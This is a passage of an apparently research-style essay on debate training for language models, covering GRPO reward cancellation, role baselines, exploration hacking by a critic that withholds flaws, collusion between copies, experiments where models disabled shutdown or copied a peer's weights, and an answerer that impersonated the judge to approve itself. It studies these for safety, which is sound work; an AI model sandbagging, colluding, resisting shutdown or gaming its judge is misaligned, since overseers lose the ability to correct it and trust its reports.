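In *Best Response Shaping*, Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) aim to train agents that cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in the Coin Game, where each player can take the other's coins. In one training step, they deliberately pool credit by having an agent play a copy of itself and crediting both players' moves with the first player's total reward.

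Their Proposition D.2 shows that, in a symmetric game, this step is proportional to training both players on the sum of their rewards. A game is symmetric if swapping the players' seats changes nothing. Two copies therefore have the same expected reward in either seat, which is half the expected sum. If the symmetric game is also zero-sum, the sum is always zero and the step has no effect.

The experiments suggest that pooling credit works as intended when agents can gain from cooperating. Agents cooperated with copies of themselves only when their training included the self-play step. These agents were small networks playing simple games, but the result seems relevant to debate, because a developer who pooled credit in a debate that wasn't quite zero-sum would be using a method designed to produce cooperation between copies.

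The corollary doesn't apply directly to an answerer and a critic, because their roles aren't symmetric. Crediting both with the answerer's reward gives the −0.112 in the last row of the table, where the corollary would give zero. The result is zero again if the developer tosses a coin to decide which copy counts as the first player. Half of the critiques are then weighted by r and the other half by 1 − r, and their effects cancel on average.

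Aghajohari and colleagues also observe that standard agents, each trained on its own reward, typically end up always defecting in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, even though both would earn more by playing tit-for-tat (cooperating first, then copying the other's last move). This is some support for the claim that agents trained myopically will defect when they have an incentive to.

### A theorem about GRPO

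Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from the company DeepSeek. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses. The trainer scores each one, subtracts the group's average score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage, which replaces the reward in the update. Responses that score above their group's average become more probable. *A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of self-distillation methods, points out that if every response in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

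Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, found a case in which a model learns nothing from GRPO even when the rewards differ. They study games in which one player picks a row of a table, the other picks a column, and the column player pays the row player the number in that cell. Their model writes strategies for both players in a single response. The case arises if a trainer scores each response twice, with r for the row player and −r for the column player, and puts both scores in the same group.

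This fails because the updates from the two roles cancel. A group of G responses produces 2G scores, which come in pairs of r and −r, so their average is zero. If their standard deviation is σ, each response has an advantage of r/σ as the row player and −r/σ as the column player. Both advantages multiply the same ∇ log π, because they belong to the same text, so the response's total contribution is zero. If all the scores are zero, σ is zero too, but then there is no signal to cancel.

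For example, if two responses score 0.6 and −0.2, the group contains 0.6, −0.2, −0.6 and 0.2, and σ is about 0.447. The first response gets advantages of 1.34 and −1.34, and the second gets −0.45 and 0.45. The cancellation is exact in every batch, so more data would not help. Rewards of r and 1 − r give the same result, since their average is always one half.

The theorem covers only the part of the update that comes from the game. Developers often add a KL penalty for moving too far from a reference model, and this can still change the weights, but only by pulling them back toward the reference. Nie and colleagues also exclude cases where the roles use separate copies of the policy or where their scores don't enter one group symmetrically. They report no training run with the merged scheme. They used the theorem as a reason to choose a different reward, which scores each response by how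 close its two strategies come to an equilibrium.

The theorem doesn't apply to an ordinary debate because the answer and the critique are different texts, written under different prompts. Each has its own ∇ log π, so the two contributions don't cancel, even if the trainer puts both roles in one group. The average of r and 1 − r is one half, so before the division a critique that reports the flaw gets 0.3 and one that omits it gets −0.4. Subtracting the average leaves the gap between them at 0.7.

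The theorem does apply if a developer has the model write an answer and a criticism of it in one response and then scores the whole response with both r and 1 − r. The model would learn nothing, because the two rewards always sum to 1. For the model to learn from this form of debate, the developer would have to credit the answer's words with r and the criticism's words with 1 − r.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, training pushes just as hard toward reporting a subtle flaw, even if reporting it earns the critic a smaller reward. Suppose the critic gets 0.2 for reporting a subtle flaw and 0.1 for leaving it out, instead of 0.8 and 0.1. If two of ten critiques of the same answer report the flaw, each of those two gets an advantage of 2 and each of the other eight gets −0.5, with either pair of rewards.

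For the same reason, doubling all the rewards doesn't make GRPO's updates any larger, though it could deter a critic with an outside interest. The division also magnifies the judge's noise. If the reward is the average of eight verdicts, one changed verdict moves it by 0.125, more than the 0.1 that depends on reporting the subtle flaw.

### Separate baselines for each role

An answerer that usually wins creates a different problem for shared training. Suppose the average answer earns 0.8 and the average critique earns 0.2. If the trainer subtracts a common average of 0.5 from every reward, a typical answer gets +0.3 and a typical critique gets −0.3. In each batch, the trainer then makes most sampled answers more probable and most sampled critiques less probable, regardless of quality. These effects cancel out over many batches, but in any one batch they can outweigh the difference between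 a good critique and a bad one.

Liu and colleagues keep a running average of the reward for each role in each game, and subtract that instead. When they used the plain update without these baselines, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its score on reasoning benchmarks fell from 44% to 40%. With the baselines, its responses stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters and its score rose from 40% to 47%. The paper gives inconsistent timings for the collapse in reasoning, within 100 updates in one passage and after 200 steps in another.

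Other systems use similar corrections. *MARSHAL* (2025) normalises rewards separately for each player, on the grounds that a shared baseline can obscure what each role should learn. *Tempo-Zero* (2026) uses one model to both ask and answer questions about video, and subtracts an average within each role's own groups.

A global baseline does harm by adding noise to the updates, but *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) seems to go too far in claiming that such a baseline leads to "biased gradients". Subtracting the same constant from all of a role's rewards leaves the average update unchanged, because the average of ∇ log π is zero. Separate baselines therefore make training more stable, but they don't determine whether training pushes the critic to report or to spare. They add little overhead, since the trainer only has to store one more number for each role.

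### Alternating updates and frozen opponents

Another way to keep the roles apart is to train them in turn. *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024) copies the current model and has the copy play both sides of a word game. The trainer then updates the model as attacker against the copy's defender, and as defender against the copy's attacker. The opponent is fixed during each calculation, so one role can't mistakenly get credit for its effect on the other.

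This holds only the opponent constant. The model in training still uses the same weights for both roles, so training it to attack also changes how it defends. If a developer trained an answerer and a critic in long alternating phases, the critic could drift during the answerer's phase, when no reward would correct it. Shorter phases would leave less time for this drift. Alternation also makes the recorded games less representative as the model changes, because they come from an older copy.

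*CasePlay* (2026) trains two models on medical case reports, one that writes questions and one that answers them. It alternates between them, updating one for several steps while the other stays frozen. Because the models don't share weights, these updates don't change the frozen one, but only one model learns at a time.

Freezing one side for the whole run is simpler still. A frozen critic can't learn to ignore flaws, but it also can't learn to find new ones the answerer comes up with. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that training with a frozen critic worked no better than training without a critic.

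Games show a similar pattern. When Liu and colleagues trained a model against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the model's win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its gains on reasoning benchmarks levelled off. They conclude that the model had learned to exploit that opponent. Performance collapsed when the model trained against an opponent that moved at random.

Training against a fixed opponent can also make a model try fewer strategies. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) compared an attacker trained alone with one trained alongside a defender that shared its weights. The attacker trained alone came to repeat a few patterns, while self-play produced varied attacks. A critic trained against a frozen answerer could similarly come to repeat one stock objection.

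Using several opponents reduces this risk. *GPT-Red* (2026), which trains attackers and defenders as separate models, reports that training against many different defenders encourages the attacker to look for each one's weakness. With only one defender, the attacker tended to converge on a single strong attack.

Old copies of the learner can supply this variety. Aghajohari and colleagues train the opponent in the Coin Game against a store of the last 512 agents, with random noise added to their parameters. Small networks take little space to store, but for a language model of 72 gigabytes, 512 full copies would need about 37 terabytes. A critic trained on old answers would also spend part of its training on flaws that the current answerer no longer produces, though this might keep it able to report them.

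### Separate weights and their price

Separate models remove the direct interference between roles, but they double the memory needed for weights. A smaller critic would reduce that memory, but it may not give the generator a useful training signal. *TraceForge* (2026) trained a small critic to tell genuine reasoning from generated imitations. Within a few hundred steps, the critic had learned shortcuts that worked on held-out examples but gave the generator nothing to learn from. The project then used a critic at least as large as the generator. Spotting imitations is a different task from finding flaws, so the result may not carry over, but it is consistent with the view that debate needs opponents of about equal strength.

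*Reflections and Fragments* separates the roles in a way that takes less memory. It freezes one base model and gives each role its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the model's behaviour. In its runs with a 35-billion-parameter model, each copy of the base model took 72 gigabytes, while the adapters and the optimizer's records for them added only about half a gigabyte. An update to one adapter can't change the other, but each role can learn only what its adapter can express.

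Even when the answerer and critic have fully separate weights, the answerer influences what the critic learns, because it determines which answers the critic sees. Separate training also doesn't remove any habits, knowledge gaps or aims the two copies shared at the start.

### Does learning to answer change the critic?

When the answerer and critic share weights, training the answerer could plausibly make the critic better or worse. Learning to solve more problems should help the model recognise more wrong solutions. But if it learns to rely on a persuasive shortcut when answering, it may stop treating that shortcut as a flaw when criticising. This could happen even if the rewards don't favour a critic that spares the answerer, since the same change to the weights could affect both behaviours.

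Liu and colleagues found evidence that learning carries over between very different prompts, almost completely for some reasoning habits and only partly for others. They used a language model to classify the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 math solutions. Late in training on the games, the trained model worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of math solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of math solutions.

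*Reflections and Fragments* measured the interaction between opposed roles more directly. For each of 500 conversations between an attacker and a defender, it calculated how each role's reward would change the shared weights, then compared the directions of the two changes. The cosine between them is 1 if they are the same, 0 if unrelated and −1 if opposite. It averaged −0.010 on harmful requests, where chance alone would typically give about ±0.003. About two thirds of the conversations had a negative value, so the roles worked against each other systematically, but only slightly.

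The controls indicate that the opposed rewards produced the conflict. When the attacker's and defender's directions came from different conversations, the conflict disappeared, with a cosine of +0.001. When *Reflections and Fragments* removed the rewards and simply made each role's own text more probable, the cosine rose to +0.059, so learning one role's text tended to make the other role's text more probable too. With separate adapters, there was no detectable conflict between the directions, and direct interference was impossible by design.

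A short calculation shows how strong the interference would have to be to reverse the critic's learning. Let g_A and g_C be the answerer's and the critic's contributions to an update. If the answers stay the same, the critic's expected reward changes in proportion to

|g_C|² + g_A · g_C.

The dot product is |g_A| × |g_C| × cosine. With a cosine of −0.01, the total is negative only if the answerer's contribution is more than 100 times as long as the critic's. At that ratio, the answerer's learning would undo everything the critic learned from its own reward.

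This probably makes a complete reversal unlikely in a balanced game, but the directions come from single conversations and are noisy, so the cosine between averages over a whole batch could be larger. The result also depends on how the trainer distributes reward over a conversation. When *Reflections and Fragments* used only the final verdict, the cosine on harmful requests was −0.057, and an answerer's contribution about 18 times as long as the critic's would be enough for a reversal. These measurements also come from attackers and defenders in a safety game. There is no comparable measurement for an answerer and a critic, so the claim that the two roles could interfere with each other's learning rests on argument alone.

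### The direction of the pressure

All of these derivations concern a single small update. *Reflections and Fragments* proves that a sufficiently small step along the defender's gradient increases its expected reward if the attacker stays fixed. It also cautions that this doesn't establish safety or convergence to an equilibrium. Once both roles change, the critic may get better at handling earlier answers while the answerer moves on to different ones.

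The strength of the push also changes during training. In the two-action example, it is 0.7 × p × (1 − p) for each flawed answer, where p is the critic's chance of reporting. This gives 0.112 at p = 20%, 0.007 at p = 1%, and zero at p = 0, where there are no reports to reinforce. The critic's average push also shrinks as the answerer learns to avoid the flawed answer. When only one answer in a hundred is flawed, the average push is a hundredth of the push per flawed answer. Training could easily end in the kind of equilibrium described earlier, with a careful answerer and a lenient critic.

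Training can also cycle. For example, the answerer might be able to introduce two kinds of flaw when the critic has time to check for only one. As the critic focuses on one kind, the answerer switches to the other, and the critic follows. The earlier result about no-regret learners describes their average play over a long run, but a developer deploys the model from a single point in that run, when its critic may be checking for the wrong flaw.

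## A critic that avoids finding flaws during training

As the two-action example showed, training can push a critic toward reporting flaws only if the critic sometimes reports them. A model with a reason to leave certain flaws unreported could exploit this by keeping its chance of reporting them extremely low throughout training, leaving almost no reports to reinforce. Ryan Greenblatt describes this strategy, called exploration hacking, in Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* (2025), and lists critics that withhold useful critiques as an important case.

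### The odds of sampling a report

Suppose the trainer samples 16 critiques of one flawed answer, and each reports the flaw with probability p. The probability that at least one reports it is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶, which is 56% for p = 0.05 but only 1.6% for p = 0.001. This formula doesn't depend on the size of the reward. Whether the reward for a report is 0.8 or 800, training has no report to reinforce if all 16 critiques leave out the flaw.

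If a whole training run includes 10,000 answers with flaws of this kind, and the critic writes 16 critiques of each, a critic with p = 0.001 will report a flaw about 160 times. GRPO would strongly reinforce each report, since a single report among 16 critiques gets an advantage of 3.87 and the other 15 critiques get −0.26 each. The critic would have to keep p below 1 in 160,000 for the expected number of reports over the run to be less than one.

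The table shows how much the starting point matters. Its last column assumes the plain policy gradient from the two-action example, with a step size of 1, one flawed answer per update, and every update equal to its expected value.

| Critic's starting chance of reporting | Chance of a report among 16 critiques | Updates until the critic reports half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56% | about 37 |
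| 0.001 | 1.6% | about 1,450 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0016% | about 1.4 million |

The same arithmetic applies to a critic that has no plan and never thinks of a certain objection. A critic that is exploration hacking could raise the objection but avoids doing so. A developer who looks only at the critic's reward can't distinguish the two, because the reward stays flat in both cases.

*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) found that language models deliberately made to underperform can resist reinforcement learning on chosen tasks while maintaining their performance on related ones. It also found that current frontier models can reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they know enough about their training.

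### Which flaws are easy to leave out

Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, by Stastny and Shlegeris, describes when this kind of avoidance is easy. Their example is a model that found an unknown security hole in Linux while reading code during its early training. A developer then trains it with a reward for breaking into a Linux machine. If the model can reliably decide to keep the hole secret, it will never use it, and the training will have almost no effect.

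A model can easily avoid a rewarded action during training if it already knows which action would earn the reward, and if that action is so unlike the alternatives that the model won't take it by chance, even when the trainer samples with a lot of randomness. Both are true of a critic that reads code in which its own copy has planted a weakness. The critic may recognise the weakness immediately, and it would not accidentally write a sentence that names the exact line and explains the attack.

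Ordinary mistakes are harder to avoid reporting, because a critic can't deliberately avoid a mistake if it doesn't know where the mistake is, and any honest search may find it. Such a critic could still use what Stastny and Shlegeris call a "low entropy" strategy, in which it picks one of several plausible approaches and always uses it. For example, it might always check the algebra in a proof and never the definitions, so it is never rewarded for checking the definitions, even if doing so would earn a higher reward. This keeps the critic from improving, but it wouldn't reliably protect any particular flaw.

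The flaws that a colluding model would most want to hide are probably also the easiest to hide. For much the same reason, Stastny and Shlegeris are pessimistic about getting a model to reveal a secret collusion signal. They are less worried about models that deliberately fail to learn new skills.

### Five stages of removing a behaviour

Brown, Kirch and colleagues (2026) broaden the idea in a framework that they developed after studying debaters instructed to hold back. They treat exploration hacking as one example of an unwanted behaviour that survives training, and ask how reinforcement learning would normally remove it. Five things have to happen, each depending on the one before:

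1. Opportunity: training presents inputs that could bring out the behaviour.
2. Failed execution: the model sometimes departs from the behaviour on those inputs.
3. Reward change: the departure changes the reward.
4. Policy update: the change in reward changes the model's weights in the right direction.
5. Generalisation: the new weights make the behaviour less likely on other inputs too.

The behaviour can survive if any one of these fails, even through an ordinary weakness in the training setup. The model doesn't need a strategy or even any awareness that it is in training.

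A critic can learn to report a kind of flaw only if answers with that flaw appear in training. Brown and colleagues give the example of a model that underperforms only when it believes the year is 2027 or later. A developer could try to elicit such behavior by varying the apparent date or by building honeypots, which are situations designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. Debate adds a difficulty, because the critic can report only the flaws that the answerer produces. If the same model plays both roles and plans to plant weaknesses only in code that the company will really use, it can leave them out of its training answers. The developer then sees a careful answerer and a critic with little to report, and the critic never has to give up reward to hide a planted weakness.

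Even when a suitable flaw turns up, training can reward the critic for reporting it only if the critic slips and does so. How often it slips depends partly on how hard it is to withhold flaws. Brown and colleagues compare two ways to fail a multiple-choice test on purpose. Always picking answer A takes no thought, while picking a wrong answer each time requires working out the right one. A critic that approves everything also has an easy task, but it gives up reward on every flawed answer and a developer would soon notice. Withholding only certain flaws is harder, because the critic has to recognise each flaw before leaving it out and may then mention it in the critique by mistake. Borderline cases cause further slips.

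Penalising some slips can train the wrong behaviour. Brown and colleagues imagine a debater that defends a wrong answer by referring to a mysterious protocol, which the judge notices and penalises. Training may then teach the debater to defend wrong answers more smoothly. Similarly, a critic might approve an answer so clumsily that the judge becomes suspicious. If the judge punishes the clumsiness and gives more convincing approvals a higher reward, training could make sparing harder to detect.

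When a critic that has been avoiding flaws slips and reports a real one, it gets a higher reward under the zero-sum scheme if the judge accepts the report. Few other rewards would reinforce a slip this dependably. But the zero-sum reward can't supply the flawed answer or cause the slip, so it can only help once both have occurred.

The zero-sum reward can also fail at the stage where it applies if noise in the judge's verdicts hides the small gain from reporting a subtle flaw. Coarse rewards have a similar effect. If the critic's reward can only be 0 or 1, a report that makes the judge slightly more doubtful often won't change it.

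A critic could also leave one flaw unreported without losing any reward by reporting another. Suppose a program contains a planted security hole and an ordinary bug that makes it fail, and reporting either one earns the critic 0.8. Even though the game is exactly zero-sum, a critic that always reports the bug and never mentions the hole loses no reward, and it would earn nothing extra if it slipped and mentioned the hole. Fixing the bug and submitting the program for a new debate restores the protection, because the hole is then the only flaw left and the critic loses reward if it doesn't report it.

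A change in reward may still have little effect on the weights. In a long debate the reward arrives only at the end, so it is hard to determine which statement led to it. Many algorithms also clip their updates, limiting how far one batch can move the model, which reduces the effect of a rare report of a flaw. If the critic already spared the answerer when training began, a KL penalty helps preserve that habit.

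The correction then has to generalise to other cases. A critic that avoids finding flaws for one overall reason may lose the whole habit after a few corrections, while a critic with separate habits for different topics may lose only one. Generalisation also failed in Brown and colleagues' own debate experiments, even though the debaters slipped often and lost reward for it. Making the reward more strictly zero-sum would not have fixed that.

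### Why self-play cuts both ways

Training a model against its own copy affects several of these stages. Brown and colleagues distinguish the incentive to collude from the difficulty of colluding. They expect most of the incentive to come from shared goals, which are likely when both debaters run on the same weights. The debaters may not share goals if their goals come from their prompts, which can differ. But a model that follows its prompt so closely is probably less prone to exploration hacking.

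Collusion is also easier between copies of the same model. Two different models might need to exchange hidden messages, for instance by steganography, which conceals a message inside ordinary-looking text, and training could penalise this if the judge noticed it. Copies that know they are copies have less need for messages, and may find it easier to agree on a code if they need one.

Brown and colleagues argue that the zero-sum reward puts strong pressure on each debater to defect from the collusion, because it translates slips very cleanly into reward changes. They conclude that exploration hacking in self-play should depend greatly on whether any slips occur at all, leaving aside odd effects of generalisation.

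If the critic slips and reports a flaw it would usually ignore, the resulting update seems likely to affect the model in both roles. It makes the model more likely to report flaws as critic and less likely to give the flawed answer as answerer. The second effect is welcome, but it can leave a careful answerer paired with a critic that is still lenient. If the model later planted a flaw in real work, the critic might not report it.

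### Do models favour their own copies?

We can only guess whether future models will share goals, but several experiments from 2025 and 2026 looked at whether current models protect or favour other models, or themselves. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes one by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz. They asked seven leading models to grade another model's work or manage the server that held its weights. Doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. Nobody told the seven models to prevent this, but all of them sometimes did. They raised scores above the shutdown threshold, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied the other model's weights to a different server.

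Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had worked well with the other model. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused the task, saying it was unethical. The models protected even peers with which they had a bad history, though less often. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team does not know why the models do this. Possible explanations include role-play, patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm, and a real motive to preserve other models.

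A replication makes special loyalty to AI look less likely. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026) repeated the core experiments with five models and found the same general pattern, although the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. It then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across the four models in this comparison, the graders protected the human about as much as the AI. The paper reports 50 runs per condition in one place and 100 in another, and either sample could have been too small to detect a modest difference.

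These results are fairly weak evidence about how a critic would behave in training. The graders were protecting a colleague from shutdown, whereas the answerer in an ordinary debate only loses reward. The researchers also did not present the colleague as a copy of the grader. The graders earned nothing for an honest score, so the experiments don't test whether a reward would have changed their behaviour. It might have, even in the most extreme case, where a grader protected its peer in 99.7% of trials. At that rate, a group of 16 samples would include at least one in which the grader didn't protect its peer about 4.7% of the time. Over thousands of prompts, training would have many such samples to reinforce.

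Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, studied something closer to a critic's work. They had ten models rate the correctness or risk of an action, such as a code patch. The models were more lenient when the action appeared in their own earlier turn than when the user presented the same action in a new conversation. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that followed malicious instructions hidden in the code. The effect was strongest when the model had just produced the action itself. Simply telling a model that it had written the action had very little effect.

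The bias also made the ratings less informative. When the model rated patches in a fresh conversation, a randomly chosen patch that passed its tests outscored a randomly chosen failing one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated its patch in the turn after writing it, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in the same turn.

A developer can avoid much of this bias by giving the critic the answer in a fresh conversation, without the answerer's earlier turns. Kenton and colleagues' critic has its own prompt, so it should be less prone to the bias than a model that reviews its own work at the end of the same conversation. Khullar and colleagues think the bias probably has different causes from deliberate collusion, though its consequences are similar. It looks more like a habit, which a zero-sum reward can probably weaken.

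*Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction* provides further evidence that recognition matters. It describes an experiment in which fine-tuning a model to better recognise its own outputs tripled how often it preferred its own wrong answers to another model's correct ones. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) also reports strong self-preference, and raises the possibility that models are biased toward their own continued existence. Such a bias would give both the answerer and the critic an interest outside the game, which could make it worthwhile for the critic to spare the answerer.

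These findings make it plausible that a critic starts training with a lower chance of reporting flaws in answers from a copy of itself. That would slow learning, as the table shows. None of the favouritism experiments found a critic that noticed it was in training and kept its reporting rate low to protect a copy.

### Evidence that no large reward remains unexplored

A critic that avoids finding flaws gives up reward, and UK AISI's safety case sketch uses this fact to address collusion. The sketch needs evidence that debate training has come close to a global equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain much by adopting a different policy. UK AISI call such evidence an exploration guarantee. If a developer could show that no untried strategy would earn substantially more, that would rule out a critic that lets many flaws pass.

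The main advantage of this approach is that the developer only has to estimate how much reward the model is missing, which is a better-defined problem than defining scheming or reading the model's intentions. The zero-sum reward matters because it makes the critic lose reward when it avoids pointing out flaws. If both roles earned more when the critic agreed, a colluding pair could already be earning as much as possible, and the guarantee would not reveal the collusion.

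The guarantee limits how often the critic can deliberately miss flaws, but doesn't rule it out. In the running example, deliberately missing a flaw lowers the critic's reward by 0.7. If a developer shows that the critic can't improve its average reward by more than 0.01, it could still be missing flaws on purpose in about 1.4% of all answers. If the flaws are subtle and missing one lowers the reward by only 0.1, the limit rises to 10%. This is acceptable for the sketch, which covers only settings where a small number of errors can't do serious damage, but it would not be enough where a single planted weakness could be disastrous.

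UK AISI suggest six possible sources of evidence:

- Developers could train a separate model to predict the returns to further exploration, and use it to check whether any high returns remain.
- They could sample many outputs from a trusted model and keep the best. If the best of 50 critiques from a weaker, trusted model earned more than the critic's usual output, the critic would clearly be missing reward.
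- They could use formal explanations of the model's internal workings to predict whether training stopped at an equilibrium or because exploration failed.
- They could look for structure in the weights that reveals whether some extra training data would have an unusually large effect on reward.
- They could study model organisms to find out whether certain methods reliably force exploration, which would make exploration hacking unlikely in the model at hand.
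- They could continue training one debater, Bob, while keeping the other, Alice, fixed. If Alice's reward hardly fell, that would be evidence that Alice had not been exploration hacking.

Using a trusted model is the easiest of these methods to apply to a critic, but it reveals only flaws that the trusted model can find. The test with a fixed Alice has a more serious weakness when both debaters are copies of the same model. If Alice is the answerer and Bob is the critic, Bob may still not report Alice's flaws at any point in the extra training. Alice's reward would then stay high because Bob never tried the reports that would lower it. The result would be more informative if Bob were a different model, or if the developer first forced Bob to explore.

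In 2025 UK AISI called the lack of any robust exploration guarantee a major gap in its argument, and strongly expected that closing it would take new techniques for examining a model's internals. It described even its view that exploration hacking is the main obstacle to reaching the right equilibrium as "mostly a hunch". It also notes that exploration guarantees are much less useful if the reward is wrong. If the judge accepts false objections, a critic that explores thoroughly may just find better ways to mislead it.

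### Training on flaws that people already know

Greenblatt proposes a more direct remedy in which developers aggressively train critics to point out flaws that humans have inserted or already know about. In a debate about an AI agent's action, these would include flaws in the action and in the other debater's arguments. The developer can train the critic to imitate examples of correct reports, so training no longer depends on the critic producing one by chance.

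This helps at the two stages where the zero-sum reward can't. Inserted flaws give the critic something to report even if the answerer produces no flaws, and the examples make reporting more probable even if the critic never reports a flaw on its own, which gives the zero-sum reward reports to reinforce. If the examples raised the chance of reporting from one in a million to 0.05, the remaining training would take about 37 updates in the simple calculation above, compared with 1.4 million.

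The method doesn't obviously work for flaws that no human could have found but that a human could understand from a critique. Developers most need a critic for these flaws. The model could report every flaw a human could find and still withhold the rest.

But the critic would have to judge correctly which flaws a human could have noticed. If it doesn't report a flaw because it believes no human could have noticed it, and a human inserted that flaw, training will correct the critic. Greenblatt suggests that this correction could spread to other flaws. The critic would become slightly more willing to report, so it would report more of the flaws it had been withholding during training, and training would reinforce those reports too. To keep some flaws hidden, a model would have to accept each correction without becoming more willing to report the others, which may be hard to sustain.

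Some evidence on how corrections spread comes from Greenblatt and colleagues, who trained models to perform poorly unless the prompt contained a password. Training on good examples usually restored the models' performance, even on inputs unlike the examples. Reinforcement learning worked reasonably well, but too slowly to suggest a rapid cascade of corrections. Greenblatt doubts that these models understood they were underperforming, so a model that did understand might respond differently.

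Stastny and Shlegeris explain how the remedy could fail. Developers hope that training on good examples will change a model's general decision about whether to underperform, but the model may just learn to make an exception for inputs like those examples. Inserted flaws could be easy to recognise, for instance if they are cruder than the flaws the model would plant itself. A critic might then report every inserted flaw but still not report the flaws its copy plants. A developer could make inserted flaws harder to recognise by using ones that the answerer itself produced and humans later discovered.

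Other models could supply examples that humans can't write. Greenblatt suggests having several different AIs explore the same task and training all of them on the best attempt. If one critic reports a flaw that the others withhold, they all learn to report it. To keep the flaw hidden, the critics would all have to agree in advance on what to leave out, and agree again after every correction. Extra copies of the same model wouldn't help much, because they would probably withhold the same flaws.

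## Training runs with zero-sum rewards and shared weights

If a zero-sum reward can break a critic's ordinary habit of going easy on the answerer, the effect should appear in training runs where nobody has given the model a reason to hold back. Kenton and colleagues describe such runs in detail. Most of the problems their critic caused came from bad objections.

### A Gemini model against itself

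The model in training was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that accuracy and soon passed it, so for most of each run a weaker model was judging a stronger one.

The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. Each had a known final answer, which the researchers used to measure accuracy but never to set rewards in the debate runs. The judge had to decide only whether the final answer was correct, regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

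For each problem, the trainer chose at random whether to train the answer or the critique. To train the critique, it generated one answer and sampled several critiques of it, so critiques that mentioned a flaw in that answer competed with critiques that didn't. The learning algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't check how it turns these rewards into updates.

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two kinds of training that had no critic. In one, the same judge read only the answer. In the other, an automatic checker rewarded correct final answers, which gives a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve.

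| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 0.726 |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 0.747 |
| True answers | 1 | 0.773 |

The critic added about two percentage points, or 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. The researchers calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but admit that this is overconfident because they counted repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Another limitation is that the three runs without a critic differ only in their random seeds, while the four debate runs use different word limits and, in one case, a different prompt.

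The larger difference came after the peak. With the judge alone, the answerer's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, whereas with a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability is more useful than the extra two points because a developer who has no true answers can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training there.

### How reliable the judge stayed

To track the judge, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge and around 0 for one that guesses. Let TP and FN be the numbers of correct answers the judge accepts and rejects, and let TN and FP be the numbers of wrong answers it rejects and accepts. Then

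MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

The coefficient falls whether the judge becomes too trusting or too harsh. The table shows this with invented figures for 100 answers, 70 of them correct.

| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 0.52 |
| After the answerer learns to mislead it | 68 of 70 | 25 of 30 | 0.25 |
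| After the critic learns to mislead it | 30 of 70 | 2 of 30 | 0.36 |

In the real runs, MCC fell steadily with the judge alone and stayed stable for much longer with a critic. If the critic had learned to let many wrong answers pass without objection, the judge would probably have become too trusting, as in the second row, and MCC would have dropped. So the stable MCC is indirect evidence against this. The critic may still have let a few flaws pass, and the researchers did not track how many wrong answers went unchallenged.

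In the runs without a critic, the answerer learned to mislead the judge by writing passages in which it impersonated the judge or the absent critic and approved its own work. About 90% of its answers did this 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one example, a boss adds nine letters in order to a pile, and a secretary always types the top one. At lunch the secretary says that letter 8 is done, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The answerer assumed that letter 9 was still to come and that the secretary would type it first, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But letter 9 might already be done, or might arrive later in the afternoon. Each possible set of k letters remaining from the first seven therefore allows k + 2 orders,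 and adding up all the cases gives 704. The answerer included an imaginary review in which the critic found no flaws, and the judge accepted the answer.

In a preliminary experiment without critiques, Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two answers to the same problem and gave a reward of 1 to the one it preferred and 0 to the other. This is also a constant-sum game between copies of one model, yet the model learned to exploit the judge even faster than with the ordinary reward. The judge was choosing between answers on grounds other than correctness, and neither answer pointed out the other's mistakes. The critic's objections therefore seem to matter more than the zero-sum reward itself.

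The researchers used a learning rate four times lower for debate, to keep training stable, and only half of each debate batch trained the answerer. They give these as reasons why debate took longer to reach its peak. The same changes could also delay when the answerer learns to exploit the judge, so some of the lasting accuracy may just reflect slower learning. A run with the judge alone at the lower rate would help separate the effect of debate from that of slower learning.

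### Earlier and later checkpoints

The answerer's win rate is a poor measure of whether either side is improving, because it can stay the same while both get better. Kenton and colleagues therefore saved copies of the model during a run with a 100-word limit on critiques. They matched the answerer from each point against critics from about 5% of the run earlier and later.

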